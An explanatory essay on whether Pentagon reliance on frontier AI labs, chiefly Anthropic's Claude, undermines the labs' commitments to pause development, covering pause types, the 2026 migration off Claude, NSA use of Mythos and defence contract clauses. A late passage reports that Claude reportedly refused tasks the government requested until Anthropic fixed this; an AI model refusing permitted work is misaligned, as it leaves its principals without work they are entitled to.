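# Would national security dependence prevent a frontier AI lab from pausing development?

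## What exactly is the claim, and what counts as a pause?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, each of which can write, program, summarise documents and do many other jobs. The usual examples are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, all of which have made deals with the US military. Frontier labs have also published rules under which they would stop training a model, or withhold a finished one, if their safeguards were inadequate for its dangers.

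Some people argue that once the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War) relies on a lab's models, the government will not let the lab pause. They add that the lab knows this, so its promise to pause is worth little. The strongest reply is that this dependence may rule out some kinds of pause but leave others open. Whether that is right depends largely on what exactly stops in a pause and how a model reaches its military users.

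### How agencies reach a model

Training produces a large file of numbers, called the model's weights. The lab or a cloud company loads that file onto servers that answer users' requests. The military mostly does not own such files. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes how the military largely rents access, which limits its capacity to oversee the models behind its decisions.

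The simplest way for an agency to use a model for unclassified work is through the public cloud, where it sends requests over the internet to the same commercial service that businesses use. Secret material requires a copy of the model on a classified network, which has no connection to the public internet. Anthropic's Claude models were the first on these networks, a lead that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) credits partly to Amazon. Claude was still the only frontier model there in February 2026, according to Defense One (2026). *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026) lists Google, OpenAI, SpaceX/xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia among the firms since cleared to deploy on them.

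An agency can also use a model without dealing with the lab, because a contractor has built it into other software. The main case is the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform that the data company Palantir owns and licenses to the military. Its tools include language models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. US forces also used Claude through Palantir in the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. According to Scientific American, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir afterwards whether the forces had used the model. A lab that has to ask may see little of how its model is used through a contractor, and it may need the contractor's help to withdraw the model.

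### What the labs have promised

A safety framework is a lab's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and on what the lab does if those safeguards are missing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. It adds that most of these initiatives remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law.

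The central part of a framework is the if-then commitment. Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gives its form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment if necessary. For instance, if a model could walk a novice through making a biological weapon, the lab would not deploy it until it had filters to block such requests and security to prevent theft of the weights. Transformer credits the idea to METR (a non-profit that tests AI models), the researcher Paul Christiano, Karnofsky and the UK government, among others. An earlier Carnegie Endowment primer (2024) presents it as a way for companies to prepare for serious risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily. The clause about delay is the pause commitment. It is conditional and covers only the lab's own models, so it is much narrower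 than a moratorium on AI.

A lab can also rewrite its commitment to pause. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic flatly pledged not to train more capable models without adequate safety measures already in place. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on Substack, says that version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed this commitment. The newsletter Memorandum says more precisely that Anthropic replaced the hard stop with two conditions, so that a pause now requires both that the company lead the field and that the risk of catastrophe be material. Independent evaluators thought this much harder to trigger. On the same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was threatening Anthropic's chief executive over terms of military use. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one, and Memorandum treats the change as a matter of commercial competition.

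### Three things that people call a pause

In a training pause, a lab stops training some or all new models but keeps running those already in service. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed such a pause in its October 2026 share prospectus, having held up the initial training of a new base model for more than a month to improve its defences against theft.

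Withholding means finishing a model but not releasing it, or releasing it only to selected users. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that the company gave access to partners including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco so that defenders would have a head start.

Withdrawal takes away a model that customers already use. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce put worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* makes clear that the company was complying with the government. The case shows that a lab can switch off a model for all its customers, but not that it would do so against the government's wishes.

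The differences are large for a military user. If Anthropic stopped training its next model, an intelligence analyst who uses Claude inside Maven to condense field reports would still have the same weights and get equally good answers. She would be using a frozen model, one that stays in service but gets no successor or upgrade. If Anthropic instead withheld a finished successor, she would be in the same position unless her agency was among the selected users. She would lose the tool only if Anthropic withdrew the model she already uses.

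A frozen model loses value over time, but how fast is disputed. Robert Dees, a retired major general who argues for models that the government itself controls, writes in *A retired general's warning* (2026) of a contest with China in which iteration cycles last weeks rather than years. Commercial buyers do move quickly. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. But how quickly firms switch tells us little about a military command that has built its procedures around an older model. Its analysts probably wouldn't notice a one-month freeze, but they would notice a two-year one.

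Refusing to allow a particular use of a model is different from pausing development. In the dispute that led the government to bar Anthropic from federal work in February 2026, the company was willing to keep supplying Claude but would not permit its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Most public statements by officials about unreliable AI vendors come from that dispute, so they apply to pauses only by analogy.

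### The argument, step by step

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows:

1. Defence and intelligence agencies come to depend on a lab's model: for some period, they cannot do certain tasks as well without it.
2. A pause by the lab would harm those agencies.
3. The government would therefore object to the pause.
4. The government has the means to compel the lab to carry on, or to punish it for stopping.
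5. The lab foresees this, and so it would not pause, or it would exempt defence work from the pause.
6. Therefore the lab's pause commitment is not credible.

A commitment to pause is credible if other people expect the lab to keep it even when doing so would hurt the lab's interests. A lab's executives may fully intend to pause, but outsiders who see the pressure coming may still expect them to give way. A lab that stops for a month when nobody objects has not shown what it would do if the Secretary of Defense objected.

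The argument does not depend on an open confrontation. If step 5 is right, the lab gives way in advance by writing a looser framework or judging a borderline model to be just under the threshold. Because this can happen without any order or threat on the record, the argument is hard to confirm or refute.

### Who has argued for it

No text found so far sets out all six steps of the argument. Writers on both sides of the debate over military AI make parts of it, starting from opposite fears.

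The first two premises come from the Pentagon's side. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, has said he was alarmed after the Venezuela raid that Claude might go down, or refuse, in the next operation. He said the leadership then saw that it was "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). The America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court, says a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or put conditions on access can create an operational risk even if the vendor has no intent to sabotage (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). TechSpot reports that government lawyers raised a related concern, that Anthropic could change its models without telling anyone.

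This is a serious case, whatever one thinks of the administration. Soldiers who plan around a tool can fairly ask to know that it will work tomorrow. Dees adds a constitutional argument that private firms, which don't answer to voters, should not hold a veto over how the country defends itself. Toh and Mullins are much more worried than he is about automated targeting, but they also think dependence on these firms weakens democratic control, and they want the government to rebuild its own capacity.

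Early evidence for the third premise comes from 2023, when some people were calling for a six-month halt to AI development. The Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, answered "No" (Demarest (2023), *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*). But he was rejecting a general halt, not one lab's decision about one model.

Writers who fear for the labs' independence focus on the fourth and fifth premises. Built In's *Why Did the Pentagon Turn on Anthropic?* argues that a company starts to look like an arm of the state when the government can rewrite its limits through procurement pressure. Failure First, a small blog, notes that a government that buys from a lab is both a source of revenue and one of the parties whose conduct the lab's safety limits should restrain. Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* stresses the size of the Pentagon's AI budget, which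 rose from $1.8 billion to $13.4 billion in fiscal 2026, and the multi-year contracts that offer labs steadier income than consumer business can. Just Security sees the same financial temptation for Anthropic's rivals.

The argument that a lab needs the government's money is weak, at least for Anthropic, which puts government agency contracts at less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue. A lab can afford to lose a customer of that size. A stronger version of the argument rests on the government's other powers. According to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake by threatening Anthropic*, the leverage lay in a supply-chain-risk exclusion, an order that would force other companies to choose between the lab and federal business, and hardly at all in the $200 million contract. To compel a lab directly, Hegseth named the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on priority government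 orders. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, finds that the Act's reach depends on what exactly the government demands. CEPA, another Washington think tank, points out that American firms may still resist defence work or attach conditions to it, whereas Chinese firms legally cannot. The fourth premise of the argument therefore needs proof.

Michael was alarmed because he thought Anthropic really might cut the military off, while the labs' defenders fear that its power to refuse isn't credible. Both can be right if the lab first shows that it can refuse and the government then makes sure it can't do so again. On this reading, the argument is a prediction that dependence will lead to the lab losing its power to refuse.

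The government could also respond more mildly. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the remedy in the Anthropic dispute was to cancel the contract. Michael wanted several labs on identical terms, for redundancy. If he gets them, the first premise becomes less true of any one lab, and a lab that pauses alone does less harm.

### Where the argument is weakest

The word "pause" has to mean the same thing in the second premise and the conclusion, but its meaning tends to shift. The harm is most obvious if the lab withdraws a model in the middle of an operation, while the conclusion concerns a promise to delay training or release. If "pause" means withdrawal throughout, the premises look fairly strong, but they show only that labs will struggle to switch off a model that soldiers are using. If it means a training pause, the conclusion is the one that matters for safety,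 but the second premise is doubtful for at least the first few months. The argument would then need evidence that the government cares enough about the next model to punish a lab for delaying it.

The exemption in the fifth premise raises a similar difficulty. A lab can easily withhold a model from the public while giving it to an agency, but it can't so easily exempt defence work from a training pause, because military and civilian uses share the same base model. Supplying a few agencies adds little risk if the worry is that criminals would misuse the model, but it may defeat most of the pause's purpose if the worry is that the model itself will misbehave or that a foreign intelligence service will steal it.

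Labs also have reasons not to pause that are unrelated to national security. Anthropic told investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Key staff may leave for labs that are still building, according to *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company as unwilling to slow down alone and wanting any slowdown to cover the whole industry. If competition already keeps a lab from stopping, national security dependence is not what prevents the pause, though it may add to the pressure. A joint pause would relieve a lab's fear of its rivals, but Michael's redundancy would then help the Pentagon least, because every supplier's next model would be late at once.

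## How much do defence and intelligence agencies depend on one lab's models?

Measuring an agency's operational dependence on a lab requires knowing how much worse off the agency would be without the lab's model, and for how long. In 2026, the Pentagon ordered Claude removed from its own systems during a war, which was close to an experiment on how long the effects would last.

### How long it took to replace Claude

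In February 2026 Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. According to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, defence and intelligence agencies reportedly used it for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, described a fairly modest role to Scientific American. Claude sat on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places, worked more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent, and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. If the Pentagon had lost Claude overnight, analysts and planners would have worked more slowly, but the military could still have fired its weapons.

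Even so, officials didn't think they could stop using Claude immediately. Twelve days before the break, one said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that there would have to be "an orderly replacement". On 27 February President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave them six months to phase it out, and the Pentagon kept using Claude in Maven, as Straight Arrow News' *Anthropic tries to repair Pentagon ties after AI used in Iran war* reports. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use in Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) adds that he was already having other models installed.

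According to Scientific American, the hardest part of replacing a model is reworking everything that people built around the old one. Staff write instructions and checks to suit one model's behaviour, and a different model may answer the same instruction in another format or refuse it. Staff have to find these problems before the next operation. Toh and Mullins cite a Reuters report of 19 March in which military users were already complaining that dumping Claude was not so easy.

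Some services found it harder than others to stop using Claude. A Marine Corps colonel said in an interview on 20 March, only three weeks after the president's order, that the Marines would not be using Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). The forces fighting Iran were still using it.

By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other companies on classified systems. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved off Anthropic's models. He said all of the Maven work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move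 all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

If Stanley and Michael were both right, Maven switched from Claude between late April and early July, less than five months after the order. The remaining systems missed the six-month deadline by a few weeks. So the Pentagon needed roughly half a year to stop using Claude.

That estimate could be too low or too high. Claude kept running while engineers installed its successors, so nobody learnt what a sudden loss would do in the first week, when the harm would be greatest. But the Pentagon started with no alternative on its classified networks, and rival models are there now, so a second migration should go faster.

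### The contractors' reprieve

Some dependence is indirect, because the companies that build weapons also use language models. In mid-July the Air Force told many of the biggest contractors to remove Anthropic's products from all the software they use for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them to stand by, saying they didn't need to remove anything for now. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, attributes the reversal to Hegseth's dilemma of wanting to punish Anthropic without handicapping the military.

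On that explanation, the contractors could not have removed Claude in six or seven weeks without doing damage. The evidence for this is thin. The August message warned that the guidance might change again depending on the litigation, and a Pentagon official called it temporary, so legal considerations may have influenced it as much as technical ones. Fortune (2026) printed a March statement in which Lockheed Martin, one of the recipients, said it was "not dependent on any single LLM vendor for any portion of our work" and expected minimal impacts. The company repeated the point after the July letter. There is no particular reason to disbelieve Lockheed, since using several vendors is an ordinary precaution, although a contractor does have an incentive to reassure its largest customer.

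### Whether the move is finished

A Pentagon spokesperson told MeriTalk in October that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). But Toh and Mullins wrote on 26 October that it was far from clear that the military had stopped relying on Anthropic's technology, and unclear whether it had found an adequate replacement.

The reports that sceptics cite about the military's struggle to replace Claude date from March, when the migration had barely begun, so they can't refute what officials said in September and October. But no outsider has verified the officials' claims, as far as is publicly known, and their figures don't quite agree. Around the time Michael was saying 90 per cent, officials told the New York Times that close to 100 per cent of the military systems that once used Claude had replaced it. Michael didn't specify whether he was counting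 systems, users or tasks, and the last tenth of a migration may well contain the hardest cases.

Michael later made a narrower claim than the spokesperson had. When CNBC asked him on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered "Not for sort of war activities", and also ruled out supply-chain work and the things that Anthropic refuses to do. This account of the interview comes from a blog post, Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Most likely, as of the start of December, Claude is gone from Maven and from nearly all the general-purpose classified work, but some use of Anthropic's models continues elsewhere in the department.

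There is hardly any evidence on whether the replacements are as good. Michael says that the troops using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. But he is a party to the dispute, and he may also have been comparing new models with whichever version of Claude was still in place after it began, which would make the replacements look better. No public test compares the analysts' work before and after the switch, so it isn't known how much worse off the agencies were.

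### The exception at the National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, kept using Anthropic's models. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, barely two months after the break, and the Pentagon found that it had barred itself from what might be the most powerful new cyberweapon available. "Panic set in," a former official told the New York Times. Michael began to describe Mythos as a separate national security matter for the whole government to handle.

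*NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relays a report that by June about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. Later in the summer, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, officials described the arrangement more cautiously, saying the agency could use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test the military's own networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos. A senior official who had recently left the government said shutting down its use would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

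These people had an interest in keeping the tool, and an agency doesn't fully depend on something it is still testing. Still, the case differs sharply from Maven. Several labs make models that can condense a field report, so the Pentagon could replace Claude for that job within months, even while fighting a war. When it thought only one lab had the capability it wanted, it made an exception to its ban. An agency may therefore depend heavily on a lab for one task and hardly at all for another, and the heavy dependence lasts only until a competitor catches up. Officials already feared that China might be months away from something comparable.

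This supports the argument that dependence prevents a pause, because a lab's safety framework is most likely to require restraint when a model can do something new and dangerous. Under such a framework, the lab should hold back a model that is unusually good at breaking into networks, but the NSA badly wants that same model. With Mythos there was no conflict, because Anthropic withheld the model from the public but supplied it to selected users, so the agency could still have it. There would be a conflict if the lab refused to supply even selected users, or withdrew the model from them.

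However, the government has itself interrupted the NSA's access. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the agency lost access to a version of the model in June because of the administration's restrictions. This happened during the 18 days of export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It suggests that the administration could tolerate some gap in access, though it may well not have foreseen the effect, given how often it changed its mind that summer. The episode also doesn't show how the administration would react if a lab chose to interrupt access.

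If the report about the engineers is right, the NSA relied on Anthropic's people as well as its model, and a copy of the weights doesn't replace the people. A lab could stop training and leave its engineers in place, but it would presumably recall them if it withdrew altogether.

### Several suppliers instead of one

Michael now says that, regardless of the quarrel, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". He gave the example of a lab that falls behind the frontier and leaves troops with a second-rate tool. In May he had called relying on a single partner irresponsible, according to *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’* (Jain, 2026). The same reasoning applies to a lab that pauses, since it would also fall behind. The Pentagon could move its users to another model, and the lab might lose the work for good.

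The Pentagon has less choice than its count of eight suppliers suggests. Some of them mainly sell chips or cloud computing, and with Anthropic out, only Google, OpenAI and xAI remain of the four usual frontier labs. Michael also says that the new models have different strengths depending on the mission. If one unit builds its work around Grok because it is fast, and another around ChatGPT because its answers are better, each unit will still depend on a single supplier even though the Pentagon has several. Having several suppliers helps only if the units have practised switching between them.

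Upgrades from an existing supplier can be quick. An unnamed Pentagon official told the New York Times that the department, already a Google customer, had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Nobody has confirmed this independently. Adding a new supplier is slower. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal for unclassified work, only on 31 August. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes their arrival as long anticipated. An agency that takes every new version within days will also notice sooner when new versions stop coming.

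In Maven, the model changed but Palantir's platform stayed the same. The platform holds data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, along with the tools that turn the data into recommended targets. Toh and Mullins consider control of the data a deeper dependency than the model. The events of 2026 partly support this view, since replacing Claude took months, while replacing Palantir would mean rebuilding the system.

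### What a frozen model would cost

If a lab pauses training, the model an agency already uses does not get worse at its job, but the agency gives up the improvements it would otherwise have had. In the litigation over Anthropic's exclusion, the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov, the version for classified networks, after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court relied instead on the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, send updates.

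The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough estimate of that improvement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, produces the index by combining the results of many tests into a single score. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a lab is level with its rivals when it stops training, has no finished model in reserve, and its rivals continue at that rate, its users will fall behind by about 14 points for each year of the pause.

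| Length of the pause | Points behind rivals that keep going |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | about 0.5 |
| One month | about 1.2 |
| Six months | 7 |
| Two years | 28 |

Epoch scores GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 126 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. After a two-year freeze, an analyst would be further behind the frontier than a GPT-4 user was when GPT-5 came out.

The gaps between competing labs are much smaller. Michael says the leader changes every month and maybe every week, which suggests that the top American labs are usually within a month or two of each other, or one to two points on the index. A two-week pause would be indistinguishable from the ordinary changes in rank. But American experts put China's best models perhaps six months or less behind those of the United States, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, so an American lab that paused alone for six months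 would fall from the front to roughly where its Chinese competitors are now. A defence official could reasonably object to that, at least if the lab were the only supplier and the official couldn't use another lab's model instead.

The calculation leaves out the fact that labs release models in steps. A short pause delays a release, and a lab with a finished but unreleased model could halt training for months before its customers saw any difference. A lab that starts with a lead also has some room to pause. But a long pause might set a lab back further than the table suggests if researchers left or progress elsewhere accelerated.

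A bigger problem is that general test scores are a poor guide to military usefulness. One official, who pays for Claude at home, told Vincent that they can do in 20 minutes with it what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed the systems. GenAI.mil has no interface through which other software can call the models, and users can't build agents on it or have it work inside their inboxes. This is one person's estimate, but the difference is twelvefold, and a model that scored half a point higher on Epoch's index wouldn't reduce it. This user, and probably many others in the military, would gain more from better access to last year's model than from a slightly better model.

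Cyber operations may be the opposite case, because a small improvement could decide whether the NSA finds a flaw before an adversary does, and an average over many tests can hide a large advantage in that one skill. Factors other than capability also matter. The appeals court cited occasions when Claude reportedly refused tasks the government requested, until Anthropic resolved the problem. Faults like these would remain if a lab that paused development also stopped maintaining its current model. But a lab can stop work on its next model and keep repairing the current one, and a defence customer would have good reason to ask for a written commitment to do so.

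### How much the lab depends on the Pentagon

A lab could also depend on the military for money. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other American AI companies. For Anthropic, the maximum was equal to about 17 per cent of its revenue for the first half of 2025, which was $1.16 billion according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*.

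The Pentagon contract, which is capped at $200 million over its life, now matters little to Anthropic's revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, citing the company's amended share prospectus, reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and $33.24 billion for the first nine months. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $200 million in about 26 hours. The cap equals 0.6 per cent of the nine-month total, and actual payments in any one year were probably lower still. Anthropic says that contracts with government agencies of all kinds bring in less than 1 per cent of its revenue, though that share may leave out sales that reach the military through firms such as Palantir.

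OpenAI has given no comparable share. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, a September 2026 Axios report, relies on unnamed sources, and OpenAI has not confirmed the figure. If it is right, $200 million is about 0.3 per cent of a year's revenue.

The Pentagon could spend more. Its entire AI budget for fiscal 2026 is $13.4 billion, about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue at the current annual rate. A lab would find it hard to lose a customer of that size, but no single lab will receive the whole budget. On present figures, the Pentagon for a while needed Anthropic's model much more than Anthropic needed the Pentagon's contract.

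Civilian agencies are moving towards Claude. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* describes an agreement of 27 October that gives federal, state and local bodies a 40 per cent discount. Anthropic says that about 500 such organisations now use Claude and that use in federal civilian agencies has grown roughly twentyfold in a year, though nobody has independently verified these figures. The company also estimates that the discount could save the government $1 billion. To save that much, agencies would have to spend about $1.5 billion at the reduced price, several times the ceiling of the Pentagon contract. They have not committed to this spending, since they pay by use with no minimum.

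## What do government contracts oblige a lab to keep supplying?

An agency that pays only for what it uses, with no minimum, has promised a lab very little. It is harder to establish what the lab has promised in return, because neither the Pentagon nor the labs have published their agreements in full. The best evidence is a set of more than 400 heavily redacted pages that The Intercept, a news site, obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act.

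### What the 2025 agreements ask for

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in mid-2025. The labs agreed to give the Pentagon access to their best language models and to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Much of the remaining work is advice, with lab staff briefing officials on model performance, commenting on the Pentagon's AI strategy, taking part in simulated crises and forecasting the risks of coming models. Under an amendment of 27 February 2026, OpenAI also supplies engineers, who can deploy to combatant commands.

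A lab could do nearly all of this during a training pause. The risk forecasts might even become more useful, since their stated purpose is to avoid "strategic surprise" from the next models, and the lab could report what led it to pause.

All four agreements mention "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, which points towards further development. The Intercept presents this refinement as something the Pentagon hoped the exchange of expertise would allow, so it looks more like a purpose of the agreements than a product with a delivery date.

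The Pentagon announced a $200 million award to OpenAI, but HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, the public record of the award, shows $1,999,998 obligated, or 1 per cent of that amount. The announced figure is therefore a poor guide to how much work OpenAI owes, though spending on later classified work may not appear in this record. The record gives a start date of 16 June 2025 and an end date that has moved from June 2026 to June 2027.

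The Intercept reports no terms on termination, minimum service or continued supply. Such terms could still exist, because the government blacked out the descriptions of deliverables that it added later. Less is publicly known about the agreements that the Pentagon reached with eight companies in May 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in July that the Pentagon had provided virtually no details of the contracts.

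Anthropic's original contract is not public either. Drawing on public and private sources, Zvi Mowshowitz says in *A Tale of Three Contracts* (2026) that it prohibited mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons with no human in the decision to kill. Anthropic also ran filters outside the model that could block a request or flag it for review. Mowshowitz couldn't establish whether the contract guaranteed Anthropic's right to run those filters or the Pentagon merely allowed it. It is also unclear whether Anthropic had a contractual right to stop supplying the model.

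### Did OpenAI agree to "minimal refusal rates"?

The deliverable closest to a training obligation in the released papers is "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". It appears in version P00003 of OpenAI's agreement, which defines mission models as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", meaning they should seldom decline a request.

OpenAI denies that it agreed to this. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the company says the document was an early draft, OpenAI rejected the phrase and the Pentagon removed it. A Pentagon spokesman says no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase.

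The Intercept may not have received the final contract. It had asked only for final documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. But a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of a version P00003. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the released text was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version. When The Intercept published its account in September, neither side had produced the correct one.

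The phrase is probably not in force today, because OpenAI's denial is specific and the company would be taking a considerable risk by lying about a document that the government may yet have to release. It is harder to say whether the phrase was ever in force, since the Pentagon's denial covers only "active" contracts and its lawyers have already been wrong once about this document.

The word "refinement" matters more for a pause than the refusal rate does. The heading about refining mission models reappears in the 27 February version, but the government redacted all the text beneath it. If the duty is still in the contract, OpenAI must do some training work for the Pentagon. Refining a model normally means training an existing one further, which is a much smaller job than building a new base model. OpenAI could therefore halt its next base model and still meet the duty, but stopping every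 training run might put it in breach.

### The standard continuity clauses

Ordinary federal contracts contain standard clauses on interrupted service from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rules, and its defence supplement. Whether these clauses bind the labs depends on the type of agreement. HigherGov lists OpenAI's award as an "other transaction", a flexible agreement that Congress authorised partly to attract firms that avoid ordinary defence contracting. Poulson, a journalist who tracks military technology contracts, notes that other transactions fall outside the FAR and says Anthropic's award is also one.

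DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* instead called all four awards indefinite-delivery contracts, an ordinary type under which an agency orders work as needed. The award record is better evidence for OpenAI's deal, and The Intercept describes all four deals as prototype agreements. If they are prototype agreements, the standard clauses apply to the labs only where negotiators included them.

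The clauses still matter because a contractor that builds a lab's model into its own software may have an ordinary contract, and the Pentagon could use an ordinary contract for its next deal with a lab. Their long-standing wording follows, but the administration began rewriting the FAR in 2025, so the text in a new contract may differ.

Under the *continuity of services* clause, a supplier that receives written notice from the contracting officer must help with the handover for up to 90 days after the contract expires. It must keep the service at the required standard and train its successor, and the government pays the reasonable costs. Ninety days is about half the time the Pentagon needed to replace Claude.

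Under the *option to extend services*, the government can require a supplier to continue at the contract's existing rates for up to six more months in total. When Hegseth broke with Anthropic, he announced that the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The identical limits may be a coincidence, since Anthropic's award was apparently not an ordinary contract. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic had to continue or chose to.

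The defence supplement adds a clause on *essential contractor services* that would most constrain a lab that wanted to withdraw a model during a war. It applies if the contract lists the service as essential and a commander or civilian equivalent has decided that interrupting it could seriously impair military operations. The supplier must then keep providing the service in a crisis, whatever the rest of the contract says, and must have a plan to do so for up to 30 days or until normal operations resume. Officials wrote the clause with events such as pandemics in mind. No public document shows it in a frontier lab's agreement, but a command that uses a model to help select targets could make a good case for including it.

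An *excusable delay* clause protects a supplier that fails to deliver through no fault of its own and for reasons beyond its control, such as floods, epidemics, strikes or acts of the government itself. Such a clause would probably have excused Anthropic when the Commerce Department's export restrictions led it to disable two models in June 2026. A lab that chose to pause would have a weaker claim. It might argue that it could not perform the contract safely, but a dangerous flaw in its own product is hardly outside its control.

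The rule is strict for resellers too. A subcontractor's failure excuses the main contractor only if neither could have prevented it and nobody else could have supplied the service. A company that has built its product around one lab's model therefore has good reason to demand that the lab promise to keep supplying it. Such private agreements could oblige a lab to keep its model available even where its own deal with the Pentagon does not.

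Only the government can end an ordinary contract whenever it likes, a right called *termination for convenience*, and it must then pay for the work done and the reasonable costs of closing down. A supplier that quits is in default and may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. It must also keep working while a dispute is being resolved. Agreements known as *other transactions* can treat the two sides more equally. A model agreement from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has long allowed either party to leave after consultation if it reasonably concludes that the results won't justify the expense. A lab with enough bargaining power could ask for a similar right on safety grounds.

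The normal remedy for breach is money, so these clauses mostly mean that a lab would have to pay damages if it stopped supplying. An order under the Defense Production Act would be a separate matter.

### "Any lawful use" and the 30-day target

In a strategy memo signed on 9 January, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July (Department of War, 2026). He also wanted models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

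The memo instructs officials, and a lab takes on the obligation only by signing a contract. Most labs have now signed similar terms. According to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, the companies in the May agreements accepted "lawful operational use". Fudan University relays a Reuters report, based on The Information, that Google agreed to "any lawful government purpose".

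An "any lawful use" clause governs what the military may do with a model, not how long the lab must supply it or whether the lab must provide a successor. A lab that has signed one can still stop training. The indirect effect may be larger. Labs commonly limit the danger of a risky model by making it refuse dangerous requests. If the clause rules out such refusals for military users, the lab loses a way to manage the risk without withdrawing the model. This matters less if the only worry is misuse, since the military vets its users.

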